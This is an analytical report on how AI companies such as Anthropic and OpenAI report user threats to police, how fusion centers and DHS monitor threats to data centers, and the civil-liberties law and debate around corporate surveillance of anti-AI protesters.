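Deciding whether to call the police is more awkward when the threat is against the company itself. In those cases, Anthropic was the possible victim and the only holder of the evidence, and it decided how much the police would see. The table compares Anthropic's cases with OpenAI's.

| Date of chat | Company | Subject of the threat or messages | How the police learned of it | Known result |
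|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 or earlier | OpenAI | Gun violence | OpenAI did not report it | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | A former girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI | Guilty plea and probation |
| August 11, 2026 | Anthropic | An elementary school in San Antonio | The FBI alerted local police | Arrest on a felony charge |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic told local police | No arrest or charge by September 4 |
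| September 26, 2026 | Anthropic | A Florida sheriff's office | Anthropic told the authorities | Felony charge |
| November 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic told the FBI | Search found nothing; charges under review |

Both Anthropic customers who threatened the company said they had been joking, and neither had been arrested or charged as of the latest reports. The two customers who allegedly threatened other people both faced felony charges. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic reported weaker threats when it was the target. But there are only four cases, and newspapers are more likely to learn about a case when it leads to an arrest or involves a famous executive. The police may also take a threat against a school more seriously than one against a company, even when the evidence is equally strong.

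These cases don't suggest that Anthropic reports threats faster when they are against its own people. It took four days to report the threat against Amodei, while the woman in Florida was charged with a felony within four days of her first message. In the Korean case, Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, according to press reports citing the police.

Comparing Anthropic's reports with OpenAI's silence before Tumbler Ridge would not settle the question either, because the companies had different rules and Anthropic made its decisions after seeing what happened to OpenAI. A fair test would compare how one company handled similar threats against itself and against strangers, including those it chose not to report. No AI company has published the figures needed for this.

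A company has somewhat more legal freedom to disclose messages when it is the target. Besides its emergency exception, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property, but it has no equally general exception for other people's property. According to the LessWrong post, the July privacy policy also allows disclosure to protect Anthropic's own safety.

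A company has good reason to treat some of these threats differently, because its protective staff may recognise a danger that they would miss if the target were a stranger. But they may also be frightened, or angry at the person who wrote the message. Anthropic could reduce the influence of those feelings by having reviewers outside its protective team decide whether to report the person, and by sending the police the relevant conversation along with its own description.

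## What police and intelligence agencies do about threats to data centers

When Anthropic reports a customer, the police have a particular person to investigate. Police and intelligence agencies also look for threats to data centers on their own, and much of what they send one another concerns public anger in general. Reporters obtained some of these documents in 2026. The best known one, from Philadelphia, acknowledges a lack of specific information about plans to attack a data center there.

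### How information moves between companies and the state

If a guard sees a man filming the gate of a data center at two in the morning, the guard's employer can call the local police or contact a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies share information about crime and threats. States and cities set up most of the roughly 80 fusion centers in the United States after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The Virginia Fusion Center's public bulletins include a link for reporting suspicious activity.

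An officer or analyst may then write a suspicious activity report, a record of behaviour that could be connected with terrorism or another crime, even if the man with the camera broke no law. If an analyst decides that the report meets a national standard, the center shares it with other centers and the FBI, which can pass it to one of its 200 joint terrorism task forces. Local police officers staff many of these alongside federal agents, according to *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*, a Common Dreams article that draws on a report by the advocacy group Defending Rights and Dissent. The group objects that the FBI can open an "assessment", its lowest level of inquiry, without any factual basis for suspecting a crime, and can use one to send an informant into a political organization.

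According to 404 Media, a bulletin is a briefing about a particular threat that a fusion center compiles for law enforcement and then shares more widely. It may not concern any identified person. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes similar reports from public material, and fusion centers reuse them.

Some of this information goes back to companies. The Virginia Fusion Center has a membership program for outsiders called Shield and publishes an infrastructure newsletter called *CIAware*. The July 2024 issue listed a story about the electricity demand of Northern Virginia's data centers alongside items about Russian sabotage and Houthi attacks on ships. Data center operators could have found all of this in the news. A call from the police about a particular man who has left home with a gun would be much more useful, but no AI company appears to have published how often it gets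 such calls.

Police and companies have good reason to share more information. The Counter Extremism Project points out that police, data center operators, utilities, planning authorities and contractors may each hold only part of the relevant information. For example, someone seen filming a data center's gate might also have visited the utility's substation. As a first step, the group recommends better information sharing between operators, utilities and local police.

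It is less clear that fusion centers are good at this. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of the centers' reports to DHS and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The centers may have improved since, but the Philadelphia document suggests that some weaknesses remain.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center is a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. In a bulletin apparently produced on December 4, 2025, its analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers and posed a physical and cyber threat in the region. The FBI uses that term for people in the United States who use or threaten violence for political or social ends without direction from abroad. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) made the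 bulletin public.

The document's section on data centers filled about three of its 13 pages, and an agency in Oregon seems to have written the section that followed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*. The newspaper said it could not independently verify the document, although an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later described it as confirmed. In the statements quoted in both pieces, the police did not dispute that the document was genuine.

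The analysts listed their sources as "online news articles, a journal article, and DHS open-source information reports", which are all public material or summaries of it. They listed no informants, arrests or tips from data center guards.

Some of the cited posts are hard to take seriously. A post on a local anti-capitalist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and urged readers to attack. It named no target, and its illustration was a cartoon of an old computer with arrows stuck in it. A Facebook meme called sabotaging data centers a moral obligation, and The Intercept found other copies unconnected to any particular site.

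Other posts deserved a closer look. People commenting on the meme had reportedly discussed a proposed Amazon data center elsewhere in Pennsylvania as a "potential target". According to the Inquirer, the analysts also found users who talked about visiting data centers with explosives. An investigator could reasonably try to identify those users, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone did.

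The analysts expressed "medium confidence" in the potential for physical or cyber threats to data centers in the region. In American intelligence work, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, while words like "likely" describe probability. Medium confidence usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks firm corroboration. Anonymous posts could support medium confidence that some people online want data centers attacked, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone near Philadelphia would carry out an attack. The word "potential" also makes the judgement almost impossible to disprove, since nearly any large building could face a threat.

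The bulletin acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers in the area but predicted that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting". Escalation implies earlier targeting, but the published excerpts don't describe any attack on a local site.

In the short term, they expected "significant pushback" against three proposed data centers near Philadelphia. They listed signs that the threat was growing: more disruptive protest, small acts of vandalism, online calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". In the longer term, they expected extremists to use cyberattacks on data centers to obtain information or money.

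Vandalism is the only short-term sign that is necessarily a crime, and the only one that seems likely to help predict an attack. A warning sign is useful if it is more common before an attack than at other times. People complain about electricity bills almost everywhere someone proposes a data center, so police who treated those complaints as a sign of danger would always be on alert.

Events since December partly support the analysts, who were right that local anger could lead to violence. Four months later, someone shot at the door of Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson's home over a data center. But the excerpts that reporters have published are about attacks on data centers, so police who relied on them would have been watching those sites instead of Gibson's home.

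Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for the Philadelphia police, said such assessments are meant to provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as a crime. He said the center respects peaceful advocacy and routinely analyses public information to identify threats to infrastructure, businesses and events. He would not tell the Inquirer whether the police were still monitoring discussion of data centers.

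Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the analysts had made a "very dangerous attempt" to present protected speech as a source of something sinister. He also objected that a passage about online talk of attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear material exaggerated the threat.

Hetznecker has the stronger argument about the list of warning signs. It is hard to treat boycotts and complaints about bills as signs of a growing extremist threat without casting suspicion on the people who take part in them. But neither news outlet reports that the police questioned or arrested anyone because of the bulletin, so there is no public evidence of direct harm to a campaigner. Pennsylvania had a similar controversy in 2010, when Governor Ed Rendell apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included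 opponents of fracking.

A bulletin from Colorado had a firmer basis, because the police had actual crimes to investigate. Analysts there warned that people were using a mapping app to find licence-plate cameras and destroy them, and that some were posting videos of the damage. Some of the app's users presumably have lawful reasons for using it.

### Photographs of data centers in Northern Virginia

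Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, in an area known as Data Center Alley. According to Texas Metro News, the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center and the Department of Homeland Security published a report describing violent anti-government extremists as a growing threat to the area. The agencies listed "photography" and "observation/surveillance" of sites as suspicious, along with threats, attempts to test security and attempted intrusion. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) suggested that anyone who photographs a data center might count as an extremist.

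That probably overstates what the analysts meant. The items on their list closely match categories in the national standard for suspicious activity reports, which police have used for years for bridges, power stations and other sites. Under that standard, an officer should not report someone for photography alone, which is lawful. The officer also needs facts that point to a crime, such as an attempt to film guards changing shifts. The press accounts don't show whether the Northern Virginia analysts repeated this condition, and without it a guard could easily conclude that anyone taking pictures should be reported.

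Even with the condition, the FBI can receive reports about harmless people. In 2004, private guards in Boston stopped James Prigoff, a photographer of public art, as he took pictures of a gas tank with a famous painted design. A terrorism task force later traced him to his home in Sacramento, California. He and others sued over the reporting standard, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2019.

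Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and says they often describe vague or innocent behaviour. The threshold for writing one is deliberately low, and officers can do so without reasonable suspicion. By contrast, a federal regulation bars police intelligence databases that use certain federal funds from keeping information about people's political views unless it relates directly to a crime and the police have reasonable suspicion. The lower threshold for reports helps police notice patterns, such as the same car appearing at three sites, but it also means they keep information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

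### The "anti-tech extremism" label

The Northern Virginia document was among more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers that Boguslaw described in WIRED in May 2026. He found agencies using a new label, "anti-tech violent extremism", which does not appear in DHS or FBI public reports on domestic extremism. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau said that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

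The agencies' files cover very different conduct. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* reports that the New York bureau highlighted the arrest of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI that investigators have linked to several murders. Analysts also tracked budget meetings in Arlington and Fairfax County because residents had used them to object to data centers, according to Attack of the Fanboy. A fusion center in Western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminal groups and environmental extremists might target data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes the center's analysts as suggesting that these actors could also use the sites to mine cryptocurrency.

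The label "anti-technology extremism" can help analysts compare cases they might otherwise file under separate ideologies. The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's gate feared AI itself, for example, while the note on Gibson's doorstep was about data centers. But the Counter Extremism Project, which takes the danger seriously, says anti-technology extremism is neither a single ideology nor an organisation. The people it describes may have nothing in common except what they oppose. Opposition to data centers is also too broad a starting point for analysts, because most of the country shares it. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't explain why anyone was recording what happened at a county budget meeting.

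Private firms supply some of the information that police and intelligence agencies use. In January 2025, SITE, which monitors extremists online and has law enforcement customers, circulated bulletins about a Discord server for "neo-Luddites," who reject much of modern technology. One user had reportedly called for attacks on technology executives and power plants.

SITE's founder, Rita Katz, defended this work to WIRED. The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads* quotes her as saying that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" when they show the mood in communities linked to real harm. She also said SITE had seen "a notable spike" in online threats calling for sabotage of data centers. Reynolds replied that firms like SITE try to extract intelligence from anonymous posters whose messages are "full of in-jokes, slang, different languages, vagueness".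 In practice, he said, these firms often target people's opinions on contested subjects.

Katz's argument is reasonable for a server where someone calls for attacks on executives. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on a Discord server, though a different group ran it. Her claim of a spike is weaker because the published accounts give no numbers and SITE sells monitoring.

SITE's handling of a video about a Meta data center in Georgia supports Reynolds. The video, made by the media organisation More Perfect Union, covered how the data center affects people living nearby, and SITE flagged it in its bulletins. WIRED found that the video did not advocate violence against people or property. An analyst might want to know that the video is spreading, because threatening posts tend to come in bursts after such stories. But a police officer who reads about it in a threat bulletin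 will probably assume that its makers did something wrong.

Boguslaw has since offered a broader explanation in an interview with Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*. He argued that the security agencies that grew after 2001 need new categories of threat to sustain themselves. This is hard to test, because the attacks of April 2026 did happen and police would have looked for further attacks whatever their budgets. Still, agencies that depend on counterterrorism money have little reason to report that a threat is small.

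### Whether the 2025 terrorism memorandum applies

In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on domestic terrorism (NSPM-7). It orders the joint terrorism task forces to investigate political violence and the people who fund it. *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (The White House, 2025), the text of the memorandum, does not mention AI, technology or data centers.

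Some opponents of data centers could still fall within it. Trump named "anti-capitalism" among the motives he sees behind political violence, and his list of politically motivated terrorist acts includes trespass and destruction of property as well as assault. He also gave priority to federal arson offences. Firebombing an AI company would easily qualify, and a protester who climbed a construction site's fence might too, if prosecutors treated the trespass as political intimidation.

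Trump's memorandum, NSPM-7, created no new crimes or powers, as the ACLU of Maine and the advocacy group Free Press (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026, *Enemies of the State*) both acknowledge. American law has no procedure for designating a domestic group as terrorist. But the memorandum does change what agencies work on. The FBI now has a center for carrying it out, with staff from several agencies, including 13 people from the IRS, according to Talking Points Memo (*FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*).

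The best-known uses of the memorandum concern immigration protests. At a protest in Texas in July 2025, someone shot a police officer. After Trump signed the memorandum, prosecutors added charges of material support for terrorism, and some defendants received sentences of 30 years or more. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said in WBOI's *How President Trump's memo on domestic terrorism has targeted left-leaning protests* (2026) that the conduct behind such sentences included damaging a van and setting off fireworks. FIRE's *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* reports that Homeland Security agents in Minnesota, acting under the memorandum, infiltrated activists' meetings and compiled files on attendees.

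Prosecutors have also used it against people who post threats online. An Indianapolis man who urged others to shoot immigration agents pleaded guilty and received a year's probation. Talking Points Memo's *NSPM-7 Directed Trump’s DOJ to Target Left-Leaning Ideology* quotes the FBI's co-deputy director, Chris Raia, as saying that federal prosecutors are much more willing to bring such cases than they were five or ten years ago. Someone who threatens an AI executive online may therefore be more likely to face federal charges, whether or not anyone mentions NSPM-7. The Justice Department says political violence is "increasingly organized, radical, and dangerous" and denies that its work infringes free speech.

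There is no public case of the government applying the memorandum to opponents of data centers. WIRED connected the memorandum with the new label, but SITE was already warning fusion centers about the neo-Luddite server eight months before Trump signed it. The Philadelphia analysts were writing roughly ten weeks after he signed it, and they cited an anti-capitalist blog. This suggests the memorandum may have influenced them, but the published excerpts contain no reference to it.

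Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that Trump has turned the network of federal, state and local police built after 2001 against his political opponents. Sledge (2026) found in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* that local police had accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Trump also ordered new grants for police work on domestic terrorism, so a fusion center may have a financial reason to describe a local dispute as domestic terrorism.

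Trump's strategy also fits poorly with the attacks on AI executives and officials so far. He presents political violence as the work of organised campaigns, but NOTUS (2026) found that the authorities had released no evidence of conspirators behind several of the shootings he cited. Tracing donations would probably not have prevented the firebomb attack at Altman's home, for which prosecutors have charged one man, or the shooting in Indianapolis, which the police have not publicly linked to any group.

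### Data centers as critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. At least one federal agency is responsible for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Many data centers probably already count as part of the information technology sector, but AI has no sector of its own.

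A specific designation would mainly give AI companies better access to the government. An agency would be responsible for advising them on security, and officials could brief them on threats, including classified ones if their staff had clearances. Companies in many sectors also run information sharing and analysis centers to exchange warnings with one another and the government. In July 2025 the White House called for DHS to set one up for AI. Designation alone would not pay for guards, provide air defense or force companies to meet a security standard.

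Treating data centers as critical infrastructure could also affect campaigners. Federal law exempts information that companies give DHS about weaknesses in critical infrastructure from public records requests. That makes sense for a plan of the cooling system, but officials might also be quicker to refuse on security grounds when residents ask how much water the cooling uses. Some states punish trespass at critical infrastructure severely. A 2018 Louisiana law made entering a pipeline site without permission punishable by up to five years in prison. If a state added data centers to such a law, a sit-in on the grounds of one could become a serious crime.

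Anthropic suggested in 2023 that frontier AI developers could become a subsector of information technology, so that they could work more closely with the government. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek want that status for data centers in general because armed forces have begun to attack them.

In September 2024, Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats and promised operators priority access to its cybersecurity agency. The designation gave operators no new legal duties, but in November 2025 ministers introduced a bill that would require all but the smaller sites to report serious cyber incidents and meet other new duties.

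A 2022 European Union directive on cybersecurity requires data center companies above a certain size to manage risks to their systems, including physical ones such as fire and intrusion. After a serious incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

The British designation did not automatically bring harsher penalties for protesters. A separate law, the Public Order Act 2023, makes it a crime to interfere with key national infrastructure, punishable by up to a year in prison. Parliament listed railways, airports, power plants and newspaper printing works, but not data centers. Ministers could add data centers by regulation, without a new act.

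## Monitoring protest: the civil liberties dispute

American police must respect the First Amendment when they watch a protest, and a federal regulation limits what they can keep in some shared databases. Private companies face fewer restrictions. In September 2026, The American Prospect accused Anthropic of monitoring people who oppose AI, and Anthropic replied that it was only protecting its employees.

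### What the investigation shows

In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, which the magazine published on September 9, Boguslaw (2026) wrote that the company was building "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists" and accused it of a "pre-crime" approach. The term comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. If the accusation is right, Anthropic treats dissent as a sign of danger and may teach the police to do the same.

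Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its executives, has advertised for someone to track activism alongside terrorism, keeps records on people whose behaviour worries it, and reports some people to the police. It also wants to anticipate trouble. In the podcast interview Boguslaw found, a security program manager at the company said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement".

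The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic keeps a file on any campaigner. Boguslaw describes the man who claimed to have an AR-15 as "a frustrated Claude user". The other people in the police reports that journalists have described were mostly customers, along with a job applicant and a visitor to the lobby, and the journalists don't present any of them as activists. TecnoAndroid nevertheless exaggerated the claim in a headline saying that Anthropic reported anti-AI activists to the police.

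"Pre-crime" is also a poor description of the AR-15 case, because a threat to kill someone can itself be a crime, and a security team that waited for an attack before calling the police could not prevent it. But the term reflects a reasonable worry about how Anthropic handled the case. TecnoAndroid says the company may have sidestepped legal safeguards twice, by reporting the man without any formal procedure and then by withholding the evidence.

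Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Boguslaw also predicts that this designation would give AI companies more access to government intelligence and more influence over whom federal agencies regard as a threat, which would eventually lead the agencies to label ordinary opponents of data centers as extremists. Some police analysts already come close to labeling them that way without the designation. But there is no public evidence, in the Philadelphia bulletin or elsewhere, that AI companies influenced those analysts.

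Boguslaw worked from interviews, advertisements and press reports, which probably wouldn't reveal a file on a campaigner even if one existed. His article therefore gives good reason to ask Anthropic what it records about activists, but not enough evidence to answer the question.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not respond to the magazine before publication. Afterwards it rejected the headline and framing, according to TecnoAndroid. The company said it was not building a predictive system to watch activists and had never said it was. It did not dispute the wording of the job advertisement.

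Anthropic denied having a predictive system for activists, but the security manager was talking about predicting threats in general. Anthropic could be trying to predict threats, with activism among the subjects its analysts follow, and its denial could still be true. The distinction would depend on whether the analysts keep notes on the people who organise protests, and neither Anthropic nor Boguslaw has made that public.

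Anthropic has a strong case that it needs a security team, because several people had threatened it and someone had firebombed the home of a rival's chief executive. OpenAI, Google and Meta employ people for similar work. Common Dreams quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant, who mocked Anthropic for building a surveillance system to find "the ideal service exit to avoid contact with the public". But executives have no duty to walk through a demonstration, and avoiding one doesn't prevent it from taking place.

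Anthropic's claim that this is normal corporate practice is much less reassuring. Amazon gave a similar defence in 2020, when leaked reports showed its security staff following labour and environmental groups.

### What the law restricts

The First Amendment applies only to governments, so a protester can't use it to sue Anthropic for reading her posts or noting that she attended a march. She might be able to if the police had asked the company to watch her, because courts sometimes treat a private organisation as part of the state when the two act together. A company that only passes on a tip would not normally be treated this way.

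The First Amendment also offers limited protection against government surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists challenged the US Army's collection of information on lawful political activity, arguing that it discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue on that basis alone. They had to show that the program had caused them a more specific harm, or was about to.

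The California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) that the state constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the government. A claimant has to show that she could reasonably expect privacy and that the invasion of it was serious. She would probably lose if a company had only watched her march down a main street or read her public posts on X. She would have a better case if an analyst had used a false name to get into her private chat group. Californians can also sue anyone who makes a false police report about them knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, which gives companies a reason not to exaggerate when they report protesters.

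Labour law is stricter. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to spy on union activity or give workers the impression that they are. A manager can look at a picket line outside the front door, but photographing the picketers or listing their names is usually unlawful unless the employer has a solid reason, such as evidence that violence is likely. When the guards at AI companies' offices held a union rally in September 2026, the contractors who employ them could not lawfully have compiled a list of who came. Anthropic doesn't employ those guards directly, but the act can also cover a company that interferes with another employer's workers. The act does not protect ordinary members of the public who demonstrate against AI.

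The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any organised file on a named person. It applies to companies with offices in the EU and to some companies elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. A security team can usually justify keeping a record of a threat, because protecting staff is a legitimate interest. To record someone's political opinions or union membership, a company needs an additional legal ground, such as the person having plainly made them public. The company must keep the data no longer than necessary and normally has to tell people that it holds a file on them. It can delay telling them if doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of the file, as it might in a real threat case.

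A French case shows how this works for critics of a company. In 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the agrochemical company Monsanto €400,000 for failing to tell more than 200 politicians, journalists, campaigners and others that it had a file on them. A public relations firm had scored each person from one to five on qualities such as influence and support for Monsanto's products. The authority did not object to the file itself, and said that Monsanto had not needed their consent.

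California's privacy law gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete what a company holds about them, but with much broader exceptions. It excludes most information people have made public themselves, so it would not cover a file made up of someone's posts on X. A company can also refuse to delete data it needs for security. The law does require a company to disclose how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides that.

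A federal rule, 28 CFR Part 23, requires reasonable suspicion for entries in some shared police databases. Police must also review each entry within five years and delete it if it no longer qualifies. No equivalent rule covers a company's own files. An AI company in San Francisco can record that a resident spoke at three rallies and keep the note for 20 years, but a police department could not put the same note in one of these databases.

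### Whether surveillance silences people

Civil liberties groups argue that people say less when they think they are being watched, even if nothing else happens to them. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't say.

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism over 32 months, before and after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency collected. Views dropped at once by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation, and he did not find the same drop in comparison articles on other subjects. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just beforehand, so some of the drop may have been that interest fading. Penney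 also measured reading, which is easier to give up than attending a protest about your own neighbourhood.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether reminders of government surveillance make people less willing to speak. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Some of them had first read reminders that the government monitors online activity. Among those reminded, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them were less willing to speak, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. If this result carries over to AI protests, monitoring may silence moderate residents who trust the authorities more easily than committed campaigners. But the experiment used one fairly small sample and measured only what people said they would do.

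*Mapping Muslims* (2013), by a group of legal and civil rights organisations, describes a situation closer to that of a small movement. The organisations interviewed 57 people about the New York police's surveillance of Muslims. Many said they avoided talking about politics, distrusted newcomers to their mosque or student group, and worried that a friend might be an informant. The interviews show that surveillance can damage trust inside a group as well as reduce what its members say in public. They don't establish how common these reactions were, because the organisations opposed the surveillance and did not choose a random sample.

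All three works concern governments, which can put people in prison. A company can only report someone, ban them or refuse to hire them, so the effect of corporate monitoring may be smaller. No comparable study of protesters against AI companies seems to exist, and one would be difficult to carry out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that news of monitoring keeps ten people away from a typical march of 200, and that attendance usually varies by about 50 from one march to the next. Researchers would need data on nearly 400 marches before the news and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. The AI protest movement has held far fewer marches than that. So the lack of evidence that monitoring has kept people away from AI protests is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

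### Standing Rock and Amazon

Two earlier cases show what corporate monitoring of protest can become. In 2016, thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota to oppose the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The pipeline's builder, Energy Transfer, hired TigerSwan, a security company founded by military veterans. The Intercept obtained more than 100 of TigerSwan's internal documents from a contractor and published its first report on them in 2017.

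TigerSwan compared the protesters to jihadist fighters and called their movement an insurgency. The company watched them from the air, monitored their social media, tried to infiltrate their groups and sent regular intelligence reports to the police. It also ran a social media campaign to turn the public against them. North Dakota's licensing board sued it for working as a private security firm without a licence. TigerSwan denied needing one and settled in 2020 for $175,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

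Two women repeatedly sabotaged the pipeline and its construction equipment in Iowa in 2016 and 2017. They admitted this at a press conference in July 2017, and prosecutors charged them two years later. Energy Transfer therefore had good reason to want protection, but the women's confession did more to identify them publicly than any intelligence report on the camps.

In September 2020, reporters noticed that Amazon was hiring intelligence analysts to follow subjects that included "labor organizing threats against the company". Amazon withdrew the listing and said the listing had described the job inaccurately. That November, the news site Motherboard published details from leaked reports by Amazon's Global Security Operations Center. In 2019, the center's analysts had recorded the time, place and expected turnout of union events at warehouses in Europe. They had also followed the social media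 accounts of environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Fridays for Future, Greta Thunberg's youth movement. Amazon replied that any responsible business maintains security to protect its employees and buildings.

| | TigerSwan, 2016–17 | Amazon, 2019–20 | Anthropic, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Leaked internal documents | Leaked reports and a job advertisement | Interviews, job advertisements and police records |
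| Recorded protests or their timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Followed particular campaign groups | Yes | Yes | No public evidence |
| Infiltrated groups | Tried to | No evidence in the reports described here | No public evidence |
| Tried to influence public opinion through the same team | Yes | No evidence in the reports described here | No public evidence |

On the public evidence, Anthropic has done much less than TigerSwan and somewhat less than Amazon. But outsiders knew little about those two programs until documents leaked, and no documents about Anthropic's program have leaked. Amazon's advertisement described its work more accurately than the company's first explanation did. That is a good reason to take the word "activism" in Anthropic's advertisement seriously, though a single case can't show that Anthropic's analysts do the same work as Amazon's.

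The two cases also show why it matters who uses the information. Guards can use an expected turnout of 300 to decide how many barriers to put up, but a manager who wants to defeat a union can use the same figure to judge how much support the union has. The ACLU raised a similar concern about companies' use of licence-plate cameras, warning that companies have strong incentives to turn private watchlists against labour activists and customers they dislike.

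### What safeguards would have changed

A company could limit this danger by opening a file on a named person only after conduct such as a threat, an assault, an attempt to get into a building, or a search for a weapon or an executive's home. Opinions and lawful protest would never be enough. Security staff could still record the time and route of a march. The table applies this rule to cases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

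| Case | Conduct that would open a file | Warning the company might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protest near an Anthropic executive | None | None, since staff could still follow the event |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby, April 2026 | Slipping through a locked door and talking about a killing | None that is public |
| Job applicant with a false name, April 2026 | Threatening employees' children | None that is public |
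| Oklahoma customer, June 2026 | Saying he would bring a pistol | None that is public |
| Man who claimed to have an AR-15, August 2026 | His message to Claude | None that is public |
| Stop AI co-founder, November 2025 | Assaulting a colleague | His growing frustration, which his friends noticed |
| Firebombing of Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | Possibly nothing before the attack | His posts on a chat server, if they were alarming enough |

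According to the table, the rule would have done little harm in these cases, but the table may understate the harm. Anthropic says it was already tracking several people before it reported them to the police. If it started tracking them because of angry but lawful messages, the rule would have delayed those files and made it harder to see that their behavior was getting worse. A company could reduce this harm by letting staff keep a worrying message for a limited time without researching its author.

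The rule is harder to apply to civil disobedience. If trespass counts as dangerous conduct, there would be a file on everyone who sits down in OpenAI's doorway. It seems better not to count it. The blockades that the Stop AI co-founder joined in 2024 would then not have been grounds for a file on him, but they did little to distinguish him from colleagues who stayed peaceful.

Violent language also needs interpretation. Techdirt reports that another Stop AI organiser wrote in September 2024 that if the world treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". An analyst would be right to read that carefully. But the following year, the same man spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, which endangered only himself. A permanent file based on his 2024 statement would have made him look much more dangerous than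 he proved to be.

Deletion dates would help with such cases. With a one-year limit, OpenAI would have deleted its notes on the co-founder's 2024 blockades before it locked down its offices in November 2025. It would have lost little, because Stop AI itself told the company whom to look for and the court still had his case. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came eight months after OpenAI banned the user, so the company would still have had that record under a one-year limit. But some attackers take several years to act, and the Secret Service's researchers recommended keeping files for at least that long. A company could delete ambiguous reports after a year and keep explicit threats for five, the longest police can keep an entry without review under the federal regulation. It would also have to recall the photographs it gave to guards, who could otherwise keep using them after the file was deleted.

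Separating the security team from the staff who handle public relations and lobbying would not have affected any of the threats in the table. It would have stopped a security file from growing into a file like Monsanto's, and it would have prohibited TigerSwan's combination of surveillance and propaganda. Press officers and lobbyists would still need to report threats to the security team, because they may be the first to receive them. Security staff could tell the press office that a speech needs extra guards without explaining who had criticised the company.

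An outside auditor could check whether the staff obeyed these rules. In the AR-15 case, an auditor could have compared the man's messages with Anthropic's description of them to the police, and established how long the company waited before reporting him. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* puts the delay at five days, while Freedom Bunker puts it at four. Because the audit would happen afterward, it would not slow down an urgent report. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, who might never learn about notes that analysts kept outside the official files. A client like TigerSwan's, which wanted the infiltration, would probably not have hired a demanding auditor.

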